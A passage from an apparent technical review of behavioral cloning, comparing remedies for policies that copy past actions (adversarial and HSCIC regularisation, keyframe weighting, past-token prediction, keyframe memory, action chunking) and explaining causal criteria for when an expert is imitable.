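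| Task | Clone | Bottleneck only | Conditioned adversary only | Unconditioned adversary and bottleneck | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 293 | 473 | 683 | 322 | 1,086 |
| Walker2d | 592 | 962 | 929 | 1,310 | 1,296 |
| HalfCheetah | 820 | 1,260 | 1,260 | 795 | 1,250 |
| Ant | 1,750 | 2,030 | 1,970 | 1,629 | 2,150 |
| Reacher | −64 | −70 | −57 | −55 | −54 |
| Humanoid | 565 | 638 | 696 | 607 | 671 |

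The full method outperformed behavioral cloning on all six tasks. DAgger with 1,000 queries (500,000 on the humanoid) scored higher than the full method on every task, but by less than 5% on the hopper, HalfCheetah and the ant.

Conditioning the adversary on the current action made a large difference on the hopper, HalfCheetah and the ant, but the unconditioned version did equally well on the walker and Reacher. Wen and colleagues call the conditioned adversary the most important part of the method, but the bottleneck alone did about as well on three tasks. On HalfCheetah, either part alone produced the whole gain. Some of the benefit may therefore come from a general restriction on the information the features can carry.

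On the hopper, as on the walker, better control came with a higher held-out error. The clone's error was 0.89 × 10⁻³, compared with 9.48 × 10⁻³ for the conditioned adversary alone and 14.62 × 10⁻³ for an unconditioned one. The gap between the two adversaries suggests that conditioning preserves useful information.

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the method has not worked well on images. When they tested it on image versions of three robot tasks in 2021, it scored 735 on Hopper, 534 on Walker and 270 on HalfCheetah, compared with 740, 614 and 615 for ordinary behavioral cloning.

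### Giving more weight to the frames where copying fails

Keyframe weighting leaves the network alone and changes the loss:

1. Train a small network to predict each expert action from the previous actions only.
2. Record its squared error on every frame.
3. Give the frames with the largest errors more weight.
4. Train an ordinary clone, with its full observation history, on the weighted loss.

In the driving tests, the 10% of frames with the largest errors were given five times the weight of the others. In the traffic-light recording, this weighting raises the copycat's error from 1% to 5/140, or 3.6%. The network that misreads the light in 2% of frames has an expected weighted error of 2% if its mistakes are spread evenly, so minimizing the weighted error now selects it over the copycat. Steps 1 to 3 took less than 15 minutes even on the largest dataset.

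Wen and colleagues tested this in CARLA's densest traffic, with and without the car's speed as an input.

| Policy | Success with speed | Success without speed |
|---|---|---|
| Clone, one image | 42.7% | 9.2% |
| Clone, image history | 33.0% | 25.7% |
| Target-conditioned adversary | 35.7% | 27.4% |
| DAgger, 120,000 queries | 35.2% | 28.3% |
| Keyframe weighting | 43.4% | 36.8% |

When the policy could observe speed, keyframe weighting only matched a policy with no history. The researchers suggest that speed was the main information history could have added. The test without speed is therefore more informative, and in that test keyframe weighting clearly beat both cloned policies.

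The success rate depends on which frames get the extra weight. Boosting, a standard technique that repeatedly raises the weight of frames the policy itself gets wrong, cut the success rate with speed from 33.0% to 3.0%. Weighting rare kinds of action more heavily gave a rate of 20.3%.

When speed was an input, the results fit the explanation that policies learn to copy the previous action because copying gives a lower error. Keyframe weighting reduced the error on the heavily weighted frames but raised it elsewhere, and the unweighted average rose slightly. Without speed as an input, however, the new policy had a lower unweighted error than the clone even on the training data (1.67 × 10⁻² against 2.17 × 10⁻²). The clone was trained to minimise that same unweighted error, so its training had missed a better solution. Wen and colleagues suspect that optimisation finds the shortcut first and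 then gets stuck. If so, a network may learn to copy even when it could learn the right rule.

On the image versions of the robot tasks, a smoother weighting that grows exponentially with the error raised the reward from 740 to 951 on the hopper, from 615 to 819 on HalfCheetah and from 614 to 769 on the walker. The all-or-nothing weighting used for driving lowered HalfCheetah's reward to 470. Very steep weights can also leave a policy poorly trained on ordinary frames, and some driving policies trained with them failed to stay in their lane. Noisy labels are another risk, because an expert's accidental action is as hard to predict from past actions as a response to a green light.

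### Predicting the change of action

Chuang and colleagues divide the network into two streams. A memory stream receives the whole history and learns to predict the change of action, rₜ = aₜ − aₜ₋₁. A policy stream receives only the current image and the memory stream's internal features mₜ, and learns to predict the action. A stop-gradient between them prevents the policy's loss from altering the memory stream, which it could otherwise train to pass on the previous action.

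The aim is for the memory to contain as much as possible about the current action that the previous action does not already reveal. This quantity is hard to compute, but it has a lower bound:

I(mₜ; aₜ | aₜ₋₁) ≥ H(rₜ | aₜ₋₁) − H(rₜ | mₜ).

The first term on the right depends only on the data. Training the memory to predict the change reduces the second term, which raises the bound. In the traffic-light recording, the change is zero in every frame except the 51st, so the memory has to detect the light turning green.

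Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee that the memory features exclude the previous action, because the change in action sometimes depends on it. At a light that is already green, for example, a car that was braking has to change its action, while a car that was accelerating does not. A probe still recovered part of the previous action from the memory features, though with a larger error (7.50 × 10⁻²) than from the clone's features (4.83 × 10⁻²).

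In dense traffic, the method completed 52.0 routes without speed as an input, compared with 34.1 for the clone and 41.9 for keyframe weighting. In an unfamiliar town, it completed 25.7, compared with 15.3 for the clone. Timeouts, which often meant that the car had stopped and never restarted, fell from 36.1 to 23.3. The policy also passed junctions on a green light in 66.3% of cases, up from 30.6%. These results agree with the earlier frozen-frame test, in which the method stopped wrongly least often.

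The ablations make it less certain why the method works. Without the stop-gradient, the method completed 45.0 routes. It completed 41.3 when the memory stream was trained to predict the current action instead of the change, and 47.0, with a spread of 5.1 over three training runs, when that stream was trained to predict the *previous* action, which is the information it should discard. Much of the gain may therefore come from giving the policy a summary of the history that its own loss can't change. A larger network alone does not explain the gain, because a two-stream clone with the full history in both streams completed only 23.7 routes.

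### Penalising leaked information directly

An adversary can make features look cleaner than they are. If it is too weak to find the previous action in them, the encoder has no reason to remove it. In 2023, Seo, Hwang and colleagues, in *Regularized Behavior Cloning for Blocking the Leakage of Past Action Information*, replaced the adversary with a formula. Their method, PALR, minimises

cloning loss + α · HSCIC(φₜ, aₜ₋₁ | aₜ),

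where φₜ are the policy's features. HSCIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt conditional independence criterion, measures how far two variables are from being independent once a third is known. With a suitable similarity function, its average is zero exactly when the features reveal nothing about the previous action beyond what the current action already reveals. This is the same goal as the target-conditioned adversary's. The training program estimates the measure directly from the similarities between examples in a batch, so there is no second network to train and no contest between networks to stabilise.

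PALR had the highest average score in all nine test settings, which covered four simulated robots with two history lengths each and one driving task. Its lead was clear in seven of them. On the walker with two observations, it raised the normalised score from 53.0 to 79.8, while the adversary reached 63.1. On the ant with four observations, it made no real difference (64.6 against 64.4).

The researchers also found that clones with more leakage scored lower. They varied the leakage by training on 1,000 to 100,000 examples, so a shortage of data could have caused both the leakage and the low scores. The improvement from adding the penalty is better evidence that leakage itself does harm.

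The published comparisons disagree about which method is best. The first two columns of the table give figures out of 100 test drives without speed as an input. The last column gives the average of the nine normalised scores, calculated from the published results.

| Method | Wen and colleagues, 2021 | Chuang and colleagues | Seo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone with history | 25.7 | 34.1 | 56.9 |
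| Target-conditioned adversary | 27.4 | 31.2 | 58.6 |
| Keyframe weighting | 36.8 | 41.9 | 55.0 |
| Residual action prediction | – | 52.0 | 37.2 |
| PALR | – | – | 69.6 |

Each paper's method did best in that paper's own tests. Residual action prediction did best in Chuang and colleagues' driving tests but worse than ordinary behavioral cloning in all nine of Seo and colleagues' settings. Seo and colleagues attribute the poor results to the lack of a penalty on dependence between actions. The type of input may also matter. Their robot tasks used joint positions instead of images, and their driving task kept the image-processing network fixed, so the memory stream could not learn to extract new information from images.

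Seo and colleagues also describe keyframes as the frames whose actions are highly predictable from past actions, when they should be the frames whose actions are hard to predict. This is probably a slip in the text, since giving more weight to predictable frames would encourage copying, yet their keyframe policy scored 66.6 on the driving task, compared with 52.5 for the behavioral clone.

### When the previous action is a real cause

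One objection to this training is that experts sometimes do base an action on their previous one. A driver turns the wheel gradually to keep the ride smooth, or picks one side of an obstacle and sticks to it. *Training-free Behavior Cloning* (2026) relies on this link between past and future behaviour. It treats the demonstrations as a library and assumes that a compatible history identifies the expert's next action.

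Conditioning on the current action answers much of this objection. Suppose a driver's steering angle is always 0.8 times the previous angle plus 0.2 times the angle the road calls for. If the road is clear in the network's input, the encoder can compute the new angle and keep only the result. Once the new angle is known, these features give no further information about the previous one, so neither the adversary nor PALR penalises them, even though the encoder used the previous angle to compute them.

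The difficulty arises when the network has a poor view of the road. Its best guess at the new steering angle is then mostly the previous angle, and its features reveal more about the previous angle than the new angle does. The penalty pushes the encoder to discard those features, even though the driver does use the previous angle. A better camera might help more than a stronger penalty.

The methods behave differently when the expert has to stick to a plan. While the driver passes the obstacle on the left, the previous and current actions are both "left", so the adversary has nothing to penalise. In residual action prediction, the change of action is zero whichever side the driver chose, so training does little to make the memory stream record the side. If the current image does not show the side either, the policy may switch sides halfway. Keyframe weighting removes no information, so it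 is the safest of these methods when the engineer suspects the expert's past actions matter. None of the four papers tests a task that requires sticking to a plan in this way.

### What the engineer has to supply

All four methods assume that the previous action is the nuisance. The adversary and PALR could target something else, such as the dashboard light, if its value is available for every training frame, but they don't protect against a nuisance that nobody has identified. For example, the background colour in the book-pulling task is unrelated to the robot's last action, so hiding that action would not stop the policy from relying on the colour.

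A policy might copy older actions instead. At the traffic light, repeating the action from two frames ago is still right in 98 frames out of 100. Chuang and colleagues tried to address longer gaps by also predicting the change since earlier actions. Using two such targets raised the number of completed routes from 52.0 to 52.6, but using four lowered it to 50.7, so copying the most recent action seems to cause most of the problem in their driving task.

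The methods train on recordings alone, but choosing their settings required rollouts. Wen and colleagues chose the keyframe weights by the reward the resulting policies earned, and Seo and colleagues chose α by the policies' scores. Neither held-out cloning error nor the amount of leakage can replace these rollouts. On the walker, leakage kept falling as α rose, but the α with the least leakage did not necessarily give the best score. Seo and colleagues leave choosing α without rollouts as an open problem. Keyframe weighting was less sensitive to its setting, at least in driving, where weights of 4, 5 and 6 gave success rates of 41.9%, 43.4% and 41.3%.

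## Choosing what a policy sees and predicts from its history

Some tasks need memory. A robot that has to put two scoops of sugar in a cup can't tell from the current image whether it has already added one. Yet giving robots longer histories has often made them perform worse, even on tasks like this. Three recent studies offer conflicting explanations and remedies.

All three study diffusion policies, which start from random numbers and refine them step by step into actions that suit the observation. These policies usually predict an action chunk, which is a sequence of future actions. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk before the policy predicts again.

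### Predicting past actions as well as future ones

Torne and colleagues compared two kinds of policy with the same history on three simulated tasks. Regression policies, which output a single best estimate of the action, had action predictability ratios above 1, the usual sign of copying. Diffusion policies had ratios of roughly 0.01 to 0.1, so their actions depended on past actions much less than the expert's did. (The paper's main text describes predicting each action from the one before it, but its appendix describes using the previous 15.)

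Their remedy, past-token prediction (PTP), trains the policy to predict the actions it has already taken along with the future ones:

(âₜ₋ₖ, …, âₜ₊ₕ) = π(oₜ₋ₖ, …, oₜ).

The robot never carries out the predicted past actions. They are there because the policy can predict them only by extracting the earlier movements from the old images, and it can then use that information to choose future actions. The full procedure is:

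1. Train an image encoder as part of a policy that sees only two frames.
2. Freeze the encoder and store its output for every frame of the demonstrations.
3. Train a new policy head on long sequences of these stored outputs, with past and future actions as targets.
4. In use, sample several candidate sequences and carry out the one whose past actions best match those the robot really took.

Storing the encoder's outputs gave the same performance as ordinary training in a fifth of the time. Choosing among five candidates in step 4 raised success by about 5% on three difficult tasks. The other results use a single candidate.

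The table gives success rates in per cent on six simulated tasks. The last two need long memory. In one, a robot arm must return a block to its original position.

| Task | Diffusion, no history | Diffusion, history | Diffusion, history and PTP | Regression, no history | Regression, history | Regression, history and PTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 67 | 59 | 62 | 64 | 31 | 40 |
| Square | 79 | 17 | 89 | 19 | 78 | 74 |
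| Tool hang | 51 | 0 | 75 | 14 | 40 | 41 |
| Transport | 60 | 0 | 67 | 48 | 51 | 63 |
| Long square | 12 | 3 | 93 | 0 | 89 | 90 |
| Long ALOHA | 28 | 20 | 98 | 43 | 100 | 99 |

Adding history made the diffusion policies perform much worse on several tasks, and adding PTP made them perform better than they had without history. The regression policies' results are harder to reconcile with the usual account, in which copying past actions hurts performance. Torne and colleagues compared the predictability of the policies' actions with that of the expert's on square, tool hang and transport. History improved the regression policies on all three tasks, even though their actions were more predictable than the expert's. The regression policies also solved both long-memory tasks without PTP.

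The diffusion policies' low ratio may partly result from their failures, since a robot that misses grasps and moves erratically produces unpredictable actions. Lack of information does not seem to be the cause, because the policies still performed poorly without PTP when given their last 16 actions as an extra input.

On four real tasks, including moving exactly two scoops and swapping one mug for another, PTP succeeded in 70% of trials on average, compared with 15% for policies without history. Policies with history but no PTP almost never succeeded on three of the four. They missed grasps and placed objects inaccurately, while the policies without history more often made the wrong decision, such as replacing the wrong mug.

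### Too few histories in the demonstrations

Mark and colleagues blame poor coverage. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, so the demonstrations can include only a tiny share of them. Suppose a task takes ten grasps, and the expert misses 5% of them while the policy misses 30%. The policy then typically misses three grasps per rollout. Only about 2 in 200 demonstrations would have exactly three misses, and three misses can be arranged among ten grasps in 120 ways. The policy will therefore often encounter a history unlike any in its training data.

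This is covariate shift again, but in histories instead of single observations. If the explanation is right, more demonstrations should help, and on a mug-swapping task they eventually did. With 200 demonstrations, a policy with plain history succeeded in 5% of trials. As the researchers added demonstrations, up to 900, its performance first fell but eventually matched that of their own method.

They also tested whether better features would solve the problem. A simulated robot had to enter the code 1112134 on a keypad whose buttons changed places between runs. They added the training loss mentioned earlier, which trained the image encoder to predict how many digits the robot had entered and left the probe less accurate on rollouts. With this loss, the share of buttons the robot pressed correctly fell from 55.5% to 19.0%.

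Mark and colleagues conclude that coverage is the main obstacle, since even a loss on exactly the right variable, the count, made things worse. The result shows that such a loss can hurt performance, but it comes from one task. The loss rewards any cue that reveals the count on expert runs, including the expert's pace, which the policy may not reproduce.

### Predicting further ahead

The length of the action chunk also mattered on the keypad task. Mark and colleagues trained policies to predict either 10 or 50 steps ahead, then used a probe to read the number of buttons pressed from each policy's features. The probe's error grew by a factor of 7.2 from expert runs to rollouts with the short chunks, and by a factor of 2.9 with the long ones. The policies trained on short chunks also performed much worse, but chunk length made little difference to policies that received the true count.

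Policies trained to predict 50 steps at a time kept a significant advantage even when the robot carried out only 10 before the next prediction. Much of the benefit therefore comes from training, and the robot doesn't have to act for long without new observations. This is probably because the arm mostly continues its current movement over a few steps, which can be predicted from recent frames, whereas a longer chunk more often includes the next button, so predicting it requires information about which button comes next.

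Chunks should help less when the future depends on events the policy can't foresee. In the traffic-light recording, a policy that watches the light can't tell when it will turn green, so the copycat does worse than that policy only on the chunk that starts at frame 51. Its extra error is 1% whether the chunk has one step or fifty.

Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* that action chunks also help policies that have no history to copy from. On a benchmark of 90 simulated tasks, single-step policies succeeded in 68.9% of trials and chunked policies in 89.2%. Policies that chose one action at a time from an observation several steps old did better still, at 94.0%. Old observations can help because they show less of the policy's own accumulated error.

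Action chunks can also help a policy reproduce human pauses. In one task, people stopped for several steps at a drawer handle before pulling it. The image barely changes during the pause, so a policy that sees only the current image can't tell when to pull. A chunk can include the whole pause, which gives the policy a little memory without adding history to its input.

Delay explained only part of the advantage of chunking. On a tool-hanging task, chunked policies succeeded 75.2% of the time, delayed policies 51.6% and single-step policies 28.0%. The researchers argue that a chunked policy also acts like an ensemble, because it learns to predict each action from several earlier observations. When the chunked policy was used one action at a time, with a randomly varying delay, it succeeded 71.8% of the time.

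### Keeping only the key frames

Mark and colleagues' own method, Big Picture Policies (BPP), replaces the full history with a few frames that show important events. It works as follows:

1. For each task, a person writes a yes-or-no question about the event to remember, such as whether the robot has just picked up a mug.
2. A vision-language model answers the question once per second of each demonstration.
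3. The first frame of each run of "yes" answers becomes a keyframe.
4. The policy trains on the current observation and the keyframes that are at least three seconds old, because the model takes about that long to answer.
5. In use, the same model selects keyframes while the robot works.

This makes different histories look alike. In the example with ten grasps, if only successful grasps produce keyframes, a rollout with three misses gives the policy much the same input as a perfect demonstration.

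The table shows results on a real two-armed robot. The figures are success rates, except for the stacking puzzle, where the score includes partial credit for each piece placed correctly.

| Task | Current observation | Plain history | PTP | BPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a key in one of six drawers | 11.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 33.3% |
| Move two handfuls of marshmallows | 40.0% | 25.0% | 35.0% | 65.0% |
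| Swap mugs | 0.0% | 5.0% | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| Stacking puzzle (score) | 6.5% | 21.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% |

BPP did best on every task, but its lead over PTP on the puzzle was small, and each method completed the whole puzzle in only 2 of 18 runs. PTP helped when past movements revealed the state of the task, as in the mug task, where they show which mug the robot has already moved. In the drawer task, the arm pulls back the same way after finding an empty drawer as after a failed grasp, so predicting past movements doesn't train the policy to track which drawers it has searched.

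Writing the questions takes little time, but someone has to know which events matter. If the questions leave out an event the policy needs, more demonstrations will not restore it. Loose wording can also cause errors. In the marshmallow task, the model was told to answer "yes" if the gripper was open above the bowl and had been closed before. An empty gripper can meet that condition, and the robot sometimes pressed the "finished" button too early because the model had counted a drop when the gripper held nothing. *MomentMem* (2026), which trains a network to decide which frames to save, notes that rules for selecting frames may need adjusting when a task's memory requirements change.

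The method requires more computation. Labelling 200 demonstrations of up to 90 seconds each takes up to 18,000 queries, and the robot then needs one query for every second it works. The model's delay also caused some failures in the mug task, where the robot sometimes had to decide soon after the event it needed to remember. But training is faster than with plain history, taking 12.8 hours instead of 21.7 on the drawer task.

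In *Workspace Models*, Dashora, Chen and colleagues (2026) later compared their own version of the keyframe method with a network that compresses the whole history into a short list of numbers. A vision-language model labels the important parts of the images during training, but the robot doesn't need it afterwards. Over three simulated tasks and one real one, the network averaged 91.5% success, compared with 66.8% for keyframes. Each prediction took the network 49 milliseconds, compared with about 200 for keyframes.

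The keyframe policies usually retained the right information but failed at the movement, for example by choosing the correct drawer and missing its handle. Training them with slightly shifted keyframe times made them succeed more often. This suggests that the policies relied on the exact timing of the keyframes, so a shorter history can still contain a misleading cue.

### Long histories that do work

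Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, argue that plain history is less fragile than earlier work suggests. They trained nearly 200 policies with histories of up to 80 steps in simulation and 92 on a real robot. For each simulated task, they used half the usual number of demonstrations, the usual number and twice that number.

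Two of the tasks required memory. A robot had to move a block to the centre of a table, withdraw, and then return the block to the side it came from. The robot pushed the block in one task and grasped it in the other. Policies with long histories worked reasonably well on the grasping task even with 12 demonstrations. On the pushing task, 24 demonstrations were too few, but 48 gave acceptable performance.

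When long-history policies failed at pushing, they usually failed to move the block properly. When they did return it to one side, it was usually the correct side. Grasping needs less precision, since the policies often gripped the block more than a centimetre off centre and still succeeded. But clumsy movement can also result from missing memory. With short histories, the grasping policy couldn't tell which stage it had reached, so it switched between movements, became jerky and missed the block.

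The network design also mattered. The transformer design that Torne and colleagues used performed badly on several simulated tasks, even after Agarwal and colleagues enlarged it. A convolutional network that could attend to each past observation separately did much better. The choice of network may explain some of the near-zero scores for diffusion policies with plain history.

Where demonstrations were scarce, the policy was trained on histories of varying length. Training began with short histories and added longer ones over the first half. After that, 80% of training steps used the full history and the rest used a random shorter one. With half the usual demonstrations, this policy succeeded 1.25 to 2 times as often as the best policy with a fixed long history, depending on the task. This resembles the ChauffeurNet remedy.

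Each of these results comes from a single training run. In simulation, the researchers also tested several saved versions of each policy and reported the best one, so the absolute scores are probably a little too high.

### Where the three studies disagree

The studies use "plain history" to mean different things. Agarwal and colleagues' standard policies predict past actions as well as future ones, so they already include the main part of PTP. Removing the prediction of past actions lowered performance on some tasks with the usual amount of data, but had no consistent effect with less data. Their results therefore don't show that history alone is always enough for a diffusion policy.

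The papers disagree more directly about freezing the encoder. Torne and colleagues treat freezing as a way to save computation without affecting performance. Mark and colleagues found that freezing lowered the keypad score from 55.5% to 43.5%. Agarwal and colleagues found that freezing and past-action prediction each seemed to make the other more effective, except on the block-pushing task that required memory.

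Differences between the tasks could explain part of this. Freezing leaves fewer parameters to overfit, which helps with few demonstrations, but it also limits the encoder to features learned for a short-history policy. Agarwal and colleagues saw the benefit on tasks that a policy can solve with a short history. On the keypad, the encoder may have to detect in old frames whether the robot touched a button, which training on current observations alone did little to encourage. However, Torne and colleagues' long-memory tasks succeeded with frozen encoders, perhaps because the policy only had to remember an object's position, which it also needed for grasping. Torne and colleagues directly tested whether PTP requires training the encoder, but they did so on Push-T, where history brought no benefit.

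Mark and colleagues trained the encoder in their version of PTP when they compared it with BPP. If PTP works partly because its encoder is frozen, their table may understate PTP's performance.

They also disagree about whether regularisation, meaning extra losses or restrictions during training, can solve the problem without better coverage. Mark and colleagues say that its benefits are inconsistent because it doesn't supply the missing histories. But in their own real-robot tests, PTP raised the average from 12.8% to 31.8%, and Agarwal and colleagues got better results by varying the history length, without new demonstrations. Regularisation can evidently help a policy use limited data better, but it cannot teach the policy to recover from a mistake that no demonstration contains.

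Results on the marshmallow task depend heavily on the setup. Mark and colleagues' plain-history policy succeeded in 25% of trials after 250 demonstrations, while Agarwal and colleagues report high success with 100. The two studies used different robots and different histories. One policy saw four past frames taken three seconds apart, which could miss the moment of a drop, and the other saw 92 successive observations. Consistent demonstrations may also help, because they produce fewer distinct histories and a small dataset can then cover a larger share of them. Several of Mark and colleagues' other tasks had multiple demonstrators with different strategies, while a program generated Agarwal and colleagues' grasping data.

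None of the three studies had an expert label the policy's own rollouts, as in DAgger, although this would add the missing histories directly.

*Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of robot models that combine images, language and actions, advises engineers to add history only when the task needs it, and to compress whatever they add. That is a sensible default, but Agarwal and colleagues' results suggest also trying the full recent history if the task tolerates errors or demonstrations are plentiful.

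### Checking that the policy uses its memory correctly

A policy with memory can succeed without using that memory reliably. In *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026), Zhang, Xiang and Chen tested a robot policy that had to return a block to the tray it came from. They built pairs of histories that ended in identical current input but required different trays. They ran the policy with each memory, using the same random numbers, and checked which tray it moved towards.

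The policy had completed all 20 ordinary test runs, but in such runs a policy can correct a wrong first move later. In the paired test, changing the memory changed the action in all 64 pairs, but the policy reliably chose the correct tray for both histories in only 20. When the first move matters, an engineer should therefore check whether the policy chooses correctly, as well as whether changing its memory changes the action.

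## When the expert acts on something the learner cannot see

The remedies so far mostly direct the learner towards the right part of its input, which they can't do if the input doesn't contain what the expert responded to. The learner can sometimes still match the expert by using other inputs, but in other cases no amount of data is enough. Zhang and colleagues, whose example of drones filming a motorway appeared in the first section, worked out how to use a causal graph to tell these cases apart.

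### A coin that only the expert can see

Suppose a fair coin U lands on 0 or 1, and only the expert can see it. The expert's action X copies the coin, and the reward Y is 1 if X matches U and 0 otherwise. The expert always earns 1, but a learner that can't see the coin earns 0.5 on average, whatever its policy. As in the drone example, more recordings would not help.

The hidden coin is a problem only because it affects both the action and the reward. If the reward depended only on the action, for example if it were 1 whenever X = 1, the expert and a clone would both earn 0.5 on average.

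### What imitability means

Zhang and colleagues describe the task with a structural causal model, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes and random noise. The recordings contain some of these variables, including the action X. The others are latent, including the reward Y, which demonstrations often don't record. The causal graph does not show the functions. The policy space Π contains every policy that chooses X from a given list of observed inputs, none of which X affects.

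The expert's performance is imitable if Π contains a policy π that meets two conditions:

- The distribution of the observed variables, P(o), is enough to calculate π.
- P(y | do(π)) = P(y) in every model that fits the graph, where do(π) means that π chooses the action instead of the expert.

The second condition is strict because it must hold even in models where the hidden variables do as much harm as the graph allows. A negative answer therefore means that nobody can guarantee a clone will match the expert, though some clones may still do well. A positive answer guarantees only that a clone can match the expert, whose performance may be poor.

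Ordinary cloning is sound when the learner observes everything the expert acts on. Zhang and colleagues' main result covers learners whose inputs differ from the expert's.

### The π-backdoor criterion

A set of inputs Z satisfies the π-backdoor criterion if the policy is allowed to use all of them and

X and Y are independent given Z in the graph without the arrows out of X.

Deleting those arrows removes the action's effect on the reward, so any remaining association must run along a "back-door" path, which starts with an arrow into X. The inputs in Z must block every such path. Zhang and colleagues prove that the expert's performance is imitable exactly when such a set exists. The policy is then P(x | z), an ordinary clone that receives only the inputs in Z.

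The proof that this works is short. With the back-door paths blocked, setting the action has the same effect on the reward as observing it, so P(y | do(x), z) = P(y | x, z). Therefore

P(y | do(π)) = Σ P(z) P(x | z) P(y | x, z) = P(y),

where the sum runs over all values of x and z. The learner never has to know the last factor, which involves the hidden reward.

In the drone example, the tail light L creates the path X ← L → Y. The learner can't observe the light, so it can't block this path. If the light affected only the driver's action and not the reward, the recorded positions and speeds would be enough.

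A learner can sometimes match the expert using different inputs from the ones the expert used. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the example of a driver who looks ahead but hears horns from behind and from the side. A self-driving car without a microphone can match this driver if its cameras cover the front, rear and side, because the traffic in those three views determines whether a horn sounds. In the paper's toy version, the car earns the full reward of 1 with all three views, but only 0.5 without the side camera.

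### How an extra observation can do harm

Giving the learner everything available is not always safest, as a second example with coins shows. Two fair coins, U₁ and U₂, are both hidden from the learner. The expert's action is X = U₁. The learner can observe Z, which is 1 only if both coins are 1. The reward is 1 − X·U₂, so it is 0 only when the action and the second coin are both 1.

| U₁ | U₂ | Expert's action X | Z | Expert's reward |
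|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The expert earns 3/4 on average. A clone that ignores Z chooses each action half the time, independently of U₂. It loses the reward in ½ × ½ = 1/4 of cases, so it also earns 3/4.

A clone that uses Z learns to choose 1 whenever Z = 1, and a third of the time when Z = 0. This matches the expert's frequencies exactly, but the clone earns an average reward of only 2/3, even with unlimited data. When Z = 0, the expert's choice of 1 is harmless because U₂ must then be 0. The clone's choice is independent of U₂ when Z = 0, and U₂ is 1 in a third of those cases, so both are 1 in 1/9 of them, or 1/12 of all cases. These additional losses reduce the average reward from the expert's 3/4 to 3/4 − 1/12 = 2/3.

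In the graph, two arrows meet at Z on the path X ← U₁ → Z ← U₂ → Y, which makes Z a collider. A collider blocks a path unless the policy takes it, or one of its effects, into account. The coins are independent, but given Z = 0, U₁ = 1 implies U₂ = 0. Using Z therefore opens a path between the action and the reward that is not part of the action's effect.

Choosing between the clones by held-out error would select the wrong one. The lowest achievable log loss for predicting the expert's action is 1 bit without Z and 0.69 bits with it. Covariate shift doesn't explain the failure, because the learner's actions don't affect Z. Spencer and colleagues accept this kind of failure as truly causal.

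The example also shows that imitability guarantees little. A policy that always chose 0 would earn 1, more than the expert, but a learner that never sees a reward can't find that out.

Zhang and colleagues tested a similar structure using recorded car speeds from a German motorway. The learner could also observe whether a car on the left was braking, which depended on the hidden tail light and on a hidden weather variable that affected the reward. A clone that used only the speed of the car ahead nearly matched the expert's reward distribution (a distance of 0.0018). When the clone also used the left car's braking, the distance rose to 0.2937. The speeds were real, but the researchers constructed the hidden variables and the reward, and they used an automated search to find an underlying model in which the extra input does great harm. The experiment therefore shows that the problem can be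 serious, but it doesn't measure how often that happens.

### When the data help and the graph alone does not

Imitability differs from identifiability, which is whether the recordings and the graph determine how well each policy would perform. If the recordings omit the reward, identifiability always fails. Imitation may still be possible, because a clone with the right inputs matches the expert even when the reward is unknown.

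The reverse also happens. Suppose the action X affects an observed variable W, W affects the reward, and a hidden coin U affects both X and the reward. If the recordings include the reward, the "front-door" formula gives the effect of each action:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_w P(w | x) Σ_x′ P(y | x′, w) P(x′).

Now suppose the expert copies the coin, W equals X 90% of the time, and the reward is 1 when W matches the coin. (This is a slightly noisier version of Zhang and colleagues' example, because the formula requires every combination of X and W to occur.) The expert earns 0.9. The formula correctly gives 0.5 for every policy without access to the coin, so performance is identifiable but not imitable.

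Other probabilities on the same graph can make imitation possible. In another of their examples,

X = U_X ⊕ U_Y, W = X ⊕ U_W, Y = W ⊕ U_Y,

where ⊕ gives 1 when its two inputs differ. The hidden variables U_X and U_Y are 1 with probability 0.9, and U_W is 1 with probability 0.1. The expert earns 0.82. From the recordings, the front-door formula gives 0.82 for always choosing 0 and 0.18 for always choosing 1, so a policy that always chooses 0 matches the expert. A clone that reproduces the expert's frequencies would earn only about 0.70. If U_X were 1 with probability 0.7, the expert would earn 0.66, and a learner could match that by choosing 0 three quarters of the time. (The paper attributes this second result to a change in U_W, apparently a misprint.)

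Zhang and colleagues call this practical imitability. Since the reward is usually missing from the recordings, their algorithm looks for a surrogate, an observed variable S that carries all of the action's influence on the reward. It then looks for a policy that gives S the same distribution as in the demonstrations. With yes-or-no variables and a policy that uses no other inputs, the probability of choosing 1 is

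π(1) = [P(s) − P(s | do(0))] / [P(s | do(1)) − P(s | do(0))].

This is a valid probability only if the expert's P(s) lies between the values for the two actions. In 100,000 random models with one such graph, about half allowed a match. For high-dimensional data, the researchers train a generative network that follows the graph to reproduce the recordings, then test policies in it. When they replaced W with images of handwritten digits, this method came within 0.0634 of the expert's reward distribution, compared with 0.1900 for cloning.

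### Several actions in a row

Checking each action separately is not enough when one affects another. Kumor and colleagues show this with two fair coins, U₁ and U₂, that are hidden from the learner. The expert's first action is X₁ = U₁. The expert and the learner then see Z = U₁ ⊕ U₂, and the expert's second action is X₂ = Z. The reward is 1 if an even number of X₁, X₂ and U₂ are 1, and 0 otherwise. For the expert, each coin enters this count twice and cancels out, so the reward is always 1. The learner has to guess its first action, so the coins don't cancel and its average reward is 0.5. The graph for this example still satisfies an older sequential backdoor criterion, which was developed to estimate the effects of a series of actions.

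Their sequential π-backdoor criterion starts from the last action and works backwards. At each action Xᵢ, the graph shows all later actions as already following the learner's policies. In that graph, one of two conditions must hold:

1. The inputs Zᵢ, all available before Xᵢ, block every back-door path from Xᵢ to the reward.
2. Xᵢ no longer affects the reward at all.

The second condition covers mistakes that a later action can repair. Suppose a siren sounds on half of all drives, and on those drives an ambulance then comes into view. The driver slows down on hearing the siren, then repeats the first action. The reward is 1 if the second action suits the presence or absence of the ambulance.

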